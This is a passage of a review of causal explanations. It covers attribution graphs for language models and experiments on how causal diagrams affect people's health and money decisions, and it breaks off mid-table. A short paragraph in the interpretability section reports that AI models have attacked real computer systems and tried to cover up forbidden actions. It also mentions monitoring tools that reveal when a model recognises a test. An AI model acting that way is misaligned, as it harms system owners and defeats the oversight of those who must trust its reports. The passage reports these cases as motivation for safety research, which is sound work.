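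In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". Both routes lead to a group labelled "say Austin". There is also evidence of a shortcut that works alongside these steps. The researchers then changed the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
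| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features in the last test came from a similar prompt about Oakland. This test is the most convincing of the four, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. It also shows that the arrow from Texas to Austin is causal. The model's own sentence about Texas might have been equally accurate, but readers could not have confirmed that from the sentence alone.

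A model's written reasons need not match its internal steps so neatly. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept its estimate of the size. Suppressing those for the 9 gave 91, when by the same logic it should have given 92, so the graph doesn't capture everything.

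To add numbers ending in 6 and 9, people learn to write down the 5 and carry the 1. A language model's training text contains that method many times, and the model might well output it as an explanation of its own addition. A graph of that explanation would show a correct way to add two numbers but leave out the model's estimate of the sum's size.

### What the graphs miss

The Dallas graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is an impression, and they acknowledge that the figure is hard to pin down. They add that the published examples are a biased sample and that even these cover only a small part of what happens in the model.

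Ameisen and colleagues measured more systematically how closely features matched a network, mainly using a small research model with 18 layers. When features replaced the neurons with no correction for errors, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was harder because it left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The researchers also switched off features in the original model and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to what mattered. But predictions of effects many layers later were much worse.

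Ameisen and colleagues also describe prompts where the graphs fail, for several reasons:

- **Attention is fixed.** Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the question, but not to the reason the model chose 1945 over the other dates.
- **Errors can hide the important part.** The model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which nobody can interpret, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.
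- **Silent features don't appear.** The model has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it invents an answer, a researcher has to know why these features stayed silent, but the graph normally includes only active ones.
- **Features can be too specific.** The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. There was none.

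The interventions also have weaknesses. Researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the layers where the effect is largest. The way they make these changes guarantees that some of the effects on other features will agree with the graph. A change in the model's answer, such as from Austin to Sacramento, is better evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

Like the graphs in *CausalXRL*, attribution graphs describe a substitute for the original network. The substitute imitates the network's activity layer by layer, which is more demanding than imitating only its behaviour, but it can still reach the same result by a different route. In one comparison, the features reduced a long series of interactions between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" units to a single step. This made the graph easier to read but hid any back-and-forth in the original model.

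### Can people learn from them?

Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with the network and used language models to score how interpretable single features are. They left readers to judge whether the groups of features make sense. They did not test whether someone who has studied a graph can predict what the model will write next, so the benefit to readers remains unproven. The Dallas graph would suit such a test, since a reader who understands it should be able to predict the answer about Oakland after someone replaces "California" with "Texas".

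There is some evidence that these graphs are hard to read even for the people who make them. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can check what a feature does on every sum of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in their first labels, which they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for vaguer subjects such as refusals, where no complete check is possible.

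The simplified diagrams in the published examples are far easier to follow than the interactive version, which Lindsey and colleagues say is fairly complex and takes time to master. But the simplified diagrams are the researchers' own summaries, so what a reader learns from the Dallas diagram comes partly from how they chose and named the boxes. Anyone running a study would therefore have to report which version the participants saw.

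### More models and changed priorities

Other researchers soon took up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of a software library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs. The Dallas result also seems to hold beyond Claude, since researchers have found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, according to *ADAG* (2026).

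Much of the later work tries to automate the labelling, which researchers had done by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variations of the prompt that keep the sentence structure but change the names and places. A feature that stays active when Dallas is replaced with another city is probably not about Dallas. *ADAG* automates both the grouping and the labelling, and compares a language model's descriptions with those written by people. Automatic labels would save a lot of work, but their errors could be harder to notice than errors in labels that researchers had debated.

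Some researchers now doubt that the replacement features are necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread early evidence as showing that neurons are too tangled to interpret. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are also sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

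Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could draw graphs of the network's own parts without having to check whether a stand-in works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues found the opposite in 2025: features did much better than neurons on all their measures of quality. But their neuron baseline was simple and only filtered out weak activity.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, studies one kind of misleading connection between features in a single-layer model. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, so the weight suggests an influence that never occurs. An attribution graph for a single prompt avoids this problem because it includes only active features. The problem arises when researchers try to draw one graph that is valid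 for all prompts.

The goal of explaining whole networks has lost priority at two leading companies. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but it now concentrates on work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

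Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The other reasons for the change are practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why and to notice problems that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. This suggests that Anthropic no longer expects graphs like the Dallas one to together provide a full explanation soon enough to meet those needs, though it doesn't show that the Dallas graph was wrong.

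Tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitoring, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Their descriptions are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes. An investigator can learn from one that the model had recognised a test, but the description has no arrows, so the investigator still has to intervene on the model to find out whether this changed its answer.

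## Causal diagrams in everyday decisions: the effect of prior knowledge

Most people who see a causal graph will have a decision to make, such as whether to pay off a debt, and will already have opinions about it. Researchers usually judge causal discovery algorithms by the accuracy of their graphs. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether accurate graphs also help people make better choices in such cases. They based their diagrams on published guidance about health and money, so an algorithm's mistakes could not affect the results.

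### Jane's weight

The first experiment had 1,718 online participants in the United States. They read about Jane, who has just started college and has heard that new students tend to gain 15 pounds in their first year. She wants to avoid this while still having fun, making friends and leaving time to study. Participants had to choose the one thing she should do.

A third of the participants saw only the question. Another third also read a short text about what affects body weight, and the rest saw the same information as a diagram. In the diagram, arrows pointed to body weight from several direct causes, including a healthy diet and a recommended amount of exercise. The diagram also included an indirect cause, apparently social pressure, which leads to drinking alcohol, judging from comments in a later study that reused the question. A plus or minus sign on each arrow showed whether the cause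 promoted or prevented its effect.

The researchers counted a healthy diet as the correct answer:

| Advice for Jane | No information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk for 30 minutes every weekend | 9.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| **Maintain a healthy diet** | **88.8%** | **82.7%** | **80.1%** |
| Avoid hanging out with friends | 0.9% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Watch less TV | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Both the text and the diagram significantly reduced the share of correct answers. The difference between the two was not significant, so the harm probably came from the information rather than the graph format.

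Most of the people misled by the diagram chose the weekend walk. The diagram showed exercise as a direct cause, but half an hour a week is less than the recommended amount it listed. More people also chose avoiding friends when they had the diagram, perhaps because it would reduce social pressure. People may have looked for an option that matched something in the diagram without considering how much it would change Jane's weight.

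Almost nine in ten people answered the question correctly without help, so a diagram could raise that share by at most 11 percentage points but could lower it by much more.

### Bob's dinner

The second experiment was about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and wants to avoid insulin injections. His doctor has told him he can control the disease through diet, exercise and a healthy weight. He is about to meet his friends at a fast-food restaurant. Participants could advise him to walk there, to order a chicken sandwich instead of a hamburger, to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, or to do what he usually does. The salad and bike ride was the correct choice because it covered both diet and exercise.

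| Participants | Correct with no information | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 69.9% of 276 | 86.6% of 283 |
| With type 2 diabetes | 61.5% of 13 | 50.0% of 10 |

The diagram clearly helped people without diabetes. The fall among people with diabetes was not significant, and the groups were small. The 50% comes from ten people, so one more correct answer would have raised it to 60%. Reynolds (2020) reports the drop to 50% without mentioning the group size in a summary for the British Psychological Society, *Having too much information can lead us to make worse decisions*.

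The group without diabetes included 46 people who cared for someone with the disease, and these carers' accuracy rose from 60.9% to 87.0% with the diagram. This seems to count against Zheng and colleagues' suspicion that personal experience makes causal information harder to use. Carers presumably help to make decisions about food and exercise, so if experience were the problem, they should have gained less than everyone else.

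The two questions differ in structure as well as familiarity. Bob's correct answer combines two causes, so someone who picked the option with the most matches in the diagram would get it right. The same approach wouldn't help with Jane's question, where the diet and the walk each match one cause. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to use the same graph and answer options for a familiar and an unfamiliar topic.

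### Losing and gaining confidence

In a third experiment, the researchers gave one of the two questions to each of 887 new participants and then asked how confident they were in their answer. The earlier results held:

| Result | No information | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: correct | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Weight: very confident | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes: correct | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes: very confident | 41.7% | 68.8% |

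The diabetes figures are for people without the disease. *It's Complicated* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2021) mentions another replication of the weight result, with a different style of arrow. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the harm. But all three results come from the same question about Jane, so they don't show that a diagram would harm other decisions about weight.

Unlike the ratings in several earlier cases, people's confidence here rose and fell with their accuracy, which suggests they had some sense of whether the diagram was helping them.

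The loss of confidence seems to explain only a small part of the errors on the weight question. Seeing exercise in the diagram might make someone who was sure about the diet doubt their answer, but very confident people also did worse with the diagram, answering correctly 81.8% of the time compared with 91.5% without it. If accuracy at each level of confidence had stayed the same, the shift towards lower confidence would have lowered overall accuracy by only about 2 points instead of 12. People also reported their confidence after answering, so some of the doubt may have come from struggling with the question.

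### Switches, robots and aliens

People might also do badly because they can't read causal diagrams. To check this, the fourth experiment included three questions about invented systems: switches that control a conveyor belt, robots that make music when they see certain colours, and aliens who can plant thoughts in each other's minds.

In the alien question, Vop can pass a thought to Ker, who can pass it to Ogg, and each step works 90% of the time. Participants had to make Ogg think about ice cream. Putting the thought in Ker's mind works 90% of the time, while putting it in Vop's works only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

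| Question | Correct with text | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| Robots | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Aliens | 78.6% | 70.2% |

People could evidently use diagrams like these. They did significantly better with the diagram than with text in the robot scenario, which had more arrows to keep track of. They did significantly worse with the diagram in the alien scenario, because more of them chose Vop, who stands at the start of the chain.

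The same 586 people answered two questions about real life, where accuracy was only 65.2% with diagrams and 57.5% with text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people had difficulty combining causal information with what they already knew. That is plausible, but the real-life questions may have been harder than the invented ones. The invented questions had no comparison group without information, because people in that group could only have guessed.

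One real-life question was about James, who is close to retirement and wants to reduce the risk to his savings. The correct advice was to sell 15% of his stocks and put the money in a savings account. Accuracy fell from 70.3% without information to 58.0% with text or a diagram. This shows the harm in a second subject, with a different question and diagram.

The other question was about Alan, whose brother has diabetes and who wants to reduce his own risk. The correct advice was to drink only water at home and walk to the shop whenever he wanted a soda. Another option was to cut down on smoking, which was a cause in the diagram but had a weaker effect. Among people without diabetes, accuracy was 68.9% with no information, 74.7% with the diagram and 56.8% with text. The improvement with the diagram over no information was not significant. The large benefit seen in Bob's question therefore did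 not clearly carry over to a new question about the same disease.

All seven people with diabetes who were given no extra information got Alan's question right, compared with five of the 12 who were given text or a diagram. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Even with Bob's question included, the evidence that causal information makes people with diabetes answer less accurately comes from only 42 people.

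### Perceived and actual knowledge

The researchers suspected that what people think they know matters more than what they actually know. Someone convinced they understand diabetes may have trouble accepting a diagram that contradicts their beliefs, whether or not they are right. So in the fourth experiment, participants first compared their knowledge with that of other people their age, and later took short quizzes on finance and diabetes.

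Their self-assessments were inaccurate. The correlation between perceived and actual knowledge was 0.07 for finance, which was not significant, and −0.09 for diabetes. People with personal experience rated their knowledge of both subjects higher, but those with diabetes tended to score slightly lower on the diabetes quiz.

If perceived knowledge were the problem, diagrams should do the most harm to people who think they know a lot. The results for diabetes fit this, but those for finance point the other way:

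| Question and self-rating | No information | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: knows less than others | 67.9% | 77.9% |
| Diabetes: knows more than others | 71.4% | 63.9% |
| Finance: knows less than others | 80.6% | 51.6% |
| Finance: knows more than others | 66.7% | 62.2% |

The effect of causal information did not depend significantly on perceived knowledge for either question, so the experiment gives little support to the idea. The effect did not depend significantly on actual knowledge either, although people with higher scores on the finance quiz did better on James's question in general.

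Zheng and colleagues also considered whether experienced people had ignored the diagrams. This seems unlikely, because experienced people spent as long on the questions as everyone else, and ignoring a diagram should leave accuracy unchanged instead of lowering it. The researchers think people more likely struggled to fit the diagram to their own beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong or more detailed than the diagram. They could not observe how people made their decisions, so they left the mechanism to later work.

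### Making people notice what they don't know

In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2020) ran a more direct test by changing how much people thought they knew. They used the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how an everyday object such as a tap works until they have to explain it in detail.

In one experiment, some participants wrote a step-by-step explanation of how people develop diabetes and how treatment and lifestyle manage the symptoms. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.63 to 4.24 out of 7. Others only listed characteristics of the disease, and their ratings did not change significantly. Everyone then answered five questions about managing or preventing diabetes, with or without diagrams of up to six factors. A second experiment replaced the explanation with a 24-question quiz.

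These are the average scores of the people without diabetes:

| Before the decisions | No information | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Listed characteristics | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Explained the causes | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| No quiz | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Quiz | 72.7% | 71.8% |

Writing an explanation or taking a quiz removed the harm from the diagram, but even then people did no better with a diagram than without one. A designer could therefore get the same result by leaving the diagram out.

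It isn't clear why the exercises worked. The quiz had much the same effect whether or not people saw their score, so trying to answer may have been enough to make them notice gaps in their knowledge. They may then have used the diagram to fill those gaps. Or they may have decided to ignore the diagram and rely on their own judgement, which would bring accuracy back to the level without information. Response times fit the second explanation slightly better, because only people who had not taken the quiz spent significantly longer on the questions when they had a diagram.

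Explaining the causes had no significant effect on people with diabetes. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that these people's beliefs may be too firm for a single exercise to change. Consistent with this, people with diabetes rated their understanding more highly than people without the disease did.

The table also conflicts with the result for Bob's dinner, where a diagram about diabetes raised the accuracy of people without the disease by 17 points. Here, without the exercises, similar people did 14 or 15 points worse with diagrams. Kleinberg and Marsh describe this as a replication of the earlier harm, but for people without diabetes it reverses the earlier result. The two results don't fit a simple rule that diagrams help beginners and hurt experienced people. How well a diagram fits the question may matter more. In *It's Complicated*, the same researchers found that diagrams with only the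 relevant causes could improve decisions even about weight.

### People's own reasons

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to write down how they made their decisions. Each person answered four questions, including Jane's and James's, and for each question was randomly assigned either text, a diagram or no extra information. Accuracy was 61.6% without extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

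People considered many things that were not in the diagrams. One thought a healthy diet would be the hardest change for Jane to make, while another called it one of the easier options. Someone else preferred exercise to medicine because they felt doctors prescribe too many drugs. A causal graph shows what would happen if a person made a change, but not whether they could keep it up. It was therefore sensible to consider these things, even when they led to an answer the researchers counted as wrong.

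Without extra information, people who mentioned their experience or prior knowledge were more likely to be right. With a diagram, people mentioned both less often, and neither predicted accuracy. Logical reasoning, such as eliminating options one by one, was associated with better answers in all three conditions. The diagrams may have drawn people away from a way of deciding that already worked. But people chose their own way of reasoning, so the study can't show that this change caused the errors.

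People's written answers do not fit well with the idea that the weight diagram conflicted with their beliefs. In 67% of the responses about Jane, people wrote that the information fully matched their beliefs, and in only 2% that it did not match at all. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a partial match may be the hardest case, because people have to reconcile two similar accounts. A partial match was associated with significantly more errors when people read the text, but not when they saw a diagram.

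The article also concludes that people who relied entirely on the information provided were among the most accurate. But in a supplementary table from Kleinberg and colleagues, relying only on the diagram was associated with significantly lower accuracy. Question difficulty could explain some of the lower accuracy, because people relied on the information most often when they had to identify and treat an episode of low blood sugar, a question the researchers had designed to be difficult.

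Ratings in the same supplement show how little people noticed the harm. On average, they gave the diagram about Jane's weight 5.0 out of 7 for increasing their confidence in their answer. Yet in the third experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who saw a diagram for this question were less confident than those who did not. People can't easily tell how confident they would have been without the diagram.

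### The same dots with different labels

Beliefs about causes also affect how people read ordinary charts. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) made scatterplots in which people could see either a trend or separate clusters, then put different labels on the same dots. Some pairs of labels, such as engine power and car price, suggested a cause and effect that most people believe in, while others, such as savings and credit risk, did not.

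Sixty people described the charts online. When at least one pair of labels suggested a familiar cause, 89% of the main observations were about the trend and 34% used explicitly causal words, such as "leads to". When no pair did, the figures were 31% and less than 3%. Readers expect the effect on the vertical axis, but when the researchers put alcohol there and blood pressure on the horizontal axis, everyone still treated alcohol as the cause.

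Another ten people thought aloud while they looked at the charts. If a pattern fitted their beliefs, they accepted it and added details from their own knowledge, which Wang and colleagues call contextualization. If it did not, they tended to explain it away, which the researchers call rationalization. One person was shocked to see credit risk rise with savings and suggested that people with more savings make riskier investments, or that the data came from people who like risk. Three of the ten sometimes rejected a chart outright, and one wrote "Don't trust it" on a chart in which students who drank more coffee had better grades.

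Participants had good reason to doubt these charts, because the researchers had invented the relationships. The study measured what people noticed and how they justified it, not whether they were right. It also used scatterplots instead of causal graphs, and took the strength of people's beliefs from an earlier survey instead of asking the participants. Still, it helps explain how two applicants could look at the same display from a bank and reach different explanations.

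### From Jane's diet to a bank loan

The diagrams in these experiments showed how diet, exercise or investments affect a person's life, not how an AI made a decision. The closest parallel in the loan example is therefore the borrower's graph, which shows what happens when she pays off debt. Like Jane's advisers, she has to match a real option, such as selling her car or working extra hours, to a variable in the graph and judge how much the option would change that variable. People often made mistakes at this step, in a decision about money as well as in decisions about health. A bank therefore can't rule out that a correct graph will make a borrower's decisions worse.

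The mistake with the weekend walk suggests that adding amounts to the graph might help. If the graph showed the applicant that each 1,000 of debt she repays adds 1.2 points to her total, she could see that repaying 1,000 would not be enough. None of the experiments tested diagrams with numbers like these. They also give no reason to prefer a bar chart, because they compared diagrams with no information at all, and written causal information did about as much harm as a diagram.

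If the applicant only wants to predict what the program will do, the examples with switches and robots may be a better guide. She has no experience of the program's rules, and most people could follow the arrows in a graph of an unfamiliar system. But she will have opinions about how banks judge people. If the graph leaves out something she thinks is essential, such as how long she has had her job, she may assume that the program uses it anyway.

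The correct answers in these experiments are less certain than they would be for a program that decides on loans, where researchers could change an entry, run the program and see which answer was right. Here, the researchers chose the answers to fit their diagrams, and some people may have had good reasons to disagree. One question in the 2025 study was about a man with high blood pressure who wanted to reduce his risk of diabetes, and the correct answer was to take blood pressure medicine. Someone who saw high blood pressure as a sign of poor health rather than a cause of diabetes would have had no reason to choose it.

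The results are weaker evidence about doctors. Having diabetes or caring for someone who does is different from medical training, and the experiments found no sign that diagrams did more harm to people with more actual knowledge. The diagrams were also meant to be correct, so participants had no errors to find, whereas a doctor reading a graph of a diagnostic model may want to look for them. Chen, Feng and colleagues' proof implies that finding errors usually takes knowledge of one's own, so the kind of prior beliefs that hindered Jane's advisers could help a doctor.

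They could also lead the doctor to miss a real fault in the model. For example, the doctor might explain away an arrow that correctly shows ink marks affecting the model's diagnosis of melanoma, as people did with the charts they found hard to believe.

Some of the same researchers have planned work closer to this situation. According to a Lehigh University article, Kleinberg would analyse data from patients' blood sugar monitors and meals to give them causal information about their own diabetes. The patients would then have to combine an algorithm's findings, some of which might be wrong, with years of experience of their own bodies.

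## Simple, complex and mechanistic diagrams: how much to show

The diagram about Jane's weight showed causes besides the one behind the right answer, which might explain why Zheng and colleagues found that diagrams on familiar topics could do harm. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested this by comparing diagrams that showed only what a single question required with much fuller ones. Their five experiments had about 2,300 participants in total.

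### Pieces of an obesity map

The British government has published a map of the influences on obesity with more than 100 nodes. Kleinberg and Marsh drew a smaller but still complex version, then extracted the part relevant to each of their questions. In one question, Maria often has hamburgers and a few beers with friends after work, and her trousers are getting tight. She could order a gluten-free bun, replace a beer with a diet soda, see her friends less or make her own hamburgers. The small diagram for this question had only two nodes, apparently alcohol and a healthy weight, with a dashed line showing that one works against the other.

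For each question, the researchers chose a target answer, the option they thought most likely to achieve the person's goal. They randomly assigned 263 people to see the small diagrams, the complex diagram or no diagram. On the three main questions, people chose the target answer 84.1% of the time with the small diagrams, 68.1% with the complex one and 68.3% with none.

The same people had similar trouble with a complex diagram about an invented topic, so their beliefs about weight can't fully explain the difficulty. These diagrams showed an alien dance contest in which some aliens make others dance faster or slower, and they had the same structure as the diagrams about weight. Accuracy was 81.4% with the small diagrams and 62.6% with the complex one.

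### Highlighting a path and adding two nodes

The second experiment covered twelve familiar topics, including saving money, choosing a college and getting people to vote. Each topic had a complex diagram with 12 nodes and 12 to 16 arrows, and a small one showing only the paths to the target answer.

In the third experiment, people saw the whole complex diagram with the relevant path in orange. The researchers tried this first with the weight questions and then with the twelve topics.

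The fourth experiment added two nodes and their arrows to each small diagram. These additions did not change the target answer and should have helped people rule out a wrong one. For example, in a question about raising money for a cat's dental surgery, the extra path showed that public recognition helps, which counts against the option of making all donations anonymous.

These are the shares of target answers:

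| Experiment | No diagram | Small | Small plus two nodes | Complex with highlighted path | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight | 68.3% | 84.1% | – | – | 68.1% |
| 2. Twelve topics | 59.0% | 72.5% | – | – | 60.4% |
| 3a. Weight | 65.4% | – | – | 75.7% | 61.5% |
| 3b. Twelve topics | 65.8% | – | – | 81.1% | 65.1% |
| 4. Twelve topics | 54.0% | 74.6% | 63.3% | – | 58.6% |

The complex diagrams never differed significantly from no diagram, so they had no measurable benefit or harm here. People did better with the small diagrams than with complex diagrams or none every time. They also did better with highlighting than with the plain complex diagram both times, although the advantage of highlighting over no diagram was not quite significant for weight (p = 0.079). No experiment compared highlighting with cutting. On the twelve topics, the gain over no diagram was 15.3 points with highlighting,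 and 13.5 and 20.6 points with the small diagrams.

The two extra nodes removed most of the benefit. Accuracy was 11.3 points lower than with the small diagrams (p = 0.009) and not significantly higher than with no diagram.

Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that people mainly struggle to work out which part of a diagram matters, rather than to fit the diagram to what they already know. A highlighted diagram contains as much information as a plain one, so if fitting were the main problem, both should be equally hard to use. This argument is good but not decisive, because highlighting also lets people ignore the rest of the diagram, which leaves them less to fit to their own beliefs.

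### Diagrams as hints

The small diagrams in these experiments were close to hints. They contained only the causes behind the target answer, so people could find it by looking for the option that matched the diagram. For the highlighted diagrams, the researchers told people that orange marked the information most important for the question. They also write that their diagrams steer people towards the target.

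A useful further test would be to show people a small, accurate diagram of a cause behind a worse option. If they chose that option too, the benefit would come from the designer knowing the answer, not from the reader understanding the causes.

The closest thing to such a test is a fourth question about weight, which the researchers analysed separately. In it, Daniel wants to lose weight, and he likes to watch TV and cook from new recipes at weekends. He could add vegetables to his recipes or fast-forward through the commercials. The small diagram showed a chain from food advertisements through diet to weight.

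Without a diagram, 96% of people chose the vegetables and 1% chose skipping the commercials. The figures were 55% and 44% with the small diagram, and 85% and 12% with the complex one. Highlighting the chain had an effect similar to the small diagram's, with 64% choosing the vegetables and 33% skipping the commercials.

Kleinberg and Marsh don't count either answer as correct, because in a fuller diagram a cause at the start of a chain may affect the outcome by several routes. But the small diagram had only one route, and changing the diet directly is more likely to work than hoping that fewer advertisements will change it. An accurate diagram therefore moved more than four in ten people from the answer nearly everyone would otherwise have given to one that was probably weaker.

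### What people ask for

In the fifth experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each of the twelve questions:

| Choice | Share of choices | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 21% | 64.6% |
| Small | 42% | 80.2% |
| Small plus two nodes | 23% | 77.0% |
| Complex | 14% | 69.7% |

The most popular diagram also had the best results, so what people wanted partly matched what helped them. The mismatch was greatest when people chose not to see a diagram. They felt most confident about those topics, averaging 4.92 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for topics where they asked for the complex diagram, but they did worst without a diagram. Across all participants, confidence was slightly negatively correlated with accuracy (−0.15).

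People chose their own diagrams, so these results can't show how each diagram would have affected people who didn't choose it. For example, people may have asked for everything when they found a topic hard. Scores were also only about 3 points lower with the two extra nodes, a difference that was not significant, so the large drop in the fourth experiment may not be typical of people who want the extra detail.

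When they chose small diagrams, participants with a graduate education gave the target answer 65% of the time, compared with 78% or 79% for other participants. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that the graduate-educated participants may have trusted the simple information less and suspected that something was missing.

Readers notice some omissions. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, one participant called a diagram "a little oversimplified", and another wanted to know an investor's appetite for risk before giving advice. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022) tested how omissions affect trust, with 150 people and eight topics, such as why hair turns grey. They left out either the cause people mention most often (ageing, for grey hair) or the one they mention least often (illness).

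Average trust was 4.27 out of 6 for complete diagrams, 3.95 for diagrams missing the expected cause, and 4.50 for diagrams missing the unexpected one. People were also more likely to think that the designer lacked knowledge when the expected cause was missing. Trust thus depended on whether a diagram matched people's expectations, and people could trust a less complete diagram more than a complete one. In a second experiment, leaving out a step within a chain did not lower people's opinion of the diagram, and the most common explanation was that the rest of the diagram implied the missing step.

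This suggests that designers can safely shorten a chain but should be careful about removing a cause that readers expect. Kleinberg and Marsh had already proposed highlighting to reassure people that a diagram is complete, but their highlighting experiments did not measure trust.

### From two nodes to eleven

*Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making* (Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, 2023) surveyed 234 papers on causal discovery algorithms from five major AI conferences between 2000 and 2022. Of these papers, 58% tested only the algorithm's accuracy, such as the share of real causes it found. The survey found no paper that tested whether a person could use the resulting graph.

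In an experiment on how diagram size affects readers, 598 people answered eight questions with diagrams of different sizes. One question was about Jay, who works more than 60 hours a week at his startup and never spends time with his children. The target answer was to hire more people and delegate technical tasks. The smallest diagram had a single arrow from delegation to effective time management. The larger ones kept this arrow and added other causes or more steps.

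| Nodes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target answers | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

The researchers describe the decline as linear, and the trend was significant (p = 0.003), although accuracy hardly changed up to five nodes. Accuracy fell by only 6 points in total, about half the gap between small and complex diagrams in the second experiment of *Less is more*. There was no group without a diagram, so we can't tell whether the largest diagrams still helped.

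A second experiment, with 797 people, compared diagrams with and without a feedback loop, in which two variables affect each other. For Jay, staying focused improves time management, which makes it easier to stay focused. Accuracy was 74% with a loop and 69% without. Korshakova and colleagues suggest that loops encourage people to think about the system as a whole.

A simpler explanation may be that the loop distracted people less than another cause would have, since none of Jay's four options was about staying focused. Both versions had the same number of arrows, so a diagram with a loop had fewer elsewhere.

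### When could detail help?

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, argues that complex diagrams could not have been useful in these studies. Most of the wrong options were implausible, such as getting takeaway pizza to lose weight, and people only had to find the node that matched the right option, which is easier among two or three nodes than among twelve. The extra nodes in the larger diagrams contained nothing that could have improved the decision.

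The objection fits the questions about Maria and Jay well. It applies less to the two extra nodes in the fourth experiment, which were meant to help people reject a wrong option but still lowered accuracy. The general point is sound, though, since people need to know how a remedy works when they have to choose the best of several that seem reasonable.

Müller therefore chose the trimming of horses' hooves, a subject few people know. If part of a hoof grows too long, it can act as a lever and tear neighbouring parts. Bacteria infest the cracks and cause an infection called thrush. Disinfecting the cracks removes the thrush, but the infection returns within days unless someone also trims the overgrown part.

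After a 12-minute introductory video, 47 people with no experience of hoof trimming worked on five such problems. Each problem had six possible remedies:

- **Symptom:** treats only the visible problem, for example by disinfecting it.
- **Direct:** removes a cause close to the problem, for example by shortening the overgrown wall.
- **Indirect:** removes a cause three steps earlier in the same chain, on a different part of the hoof.
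- **Hidden side effect:** looks just like a direct remedy but does harm that the diagrams did not show.
- **Unrelated:** has no effect on the problem.
- **Counterproductive:** does the opposite of the direct remedy and makes the problem worse.

Each person saw a different level of information for each problem. The lowest level showed only the remedy's name. The next added a line linking the remedy to the problem if it helped or harmed. The third added one node for the key mechanism, such as leverage. The fourth replaced that node with the full chain of steps, which had one step for symptom remedies, four or five for direct ones and seven or eight for indirect ones. The highest level highlighted this chain in a graph of 18 to 20 nodes, which also included influences such as the horse's bones and the dampness of the ground. The graph was the same for all six remedies, which made them easier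 to compare.

### Indirect remedies and quick fixes

Participants rated each remedy from −5 to 5 and then chose the best. The table shows the average ratings, with the number of people who chose each remedy in brackets:

| Remedy | Name only | Effect | Key mechanism | Full chain | Chain in a large graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 3.2 (25) | 4.1 (18) | 3.9 (22) | 4.0 (22) | 3.6 (22) |
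| Direct | 0.7 (8) | 4.0 (12) | 3.9 (8) | 3.7 (5) | 3.5 (11) |
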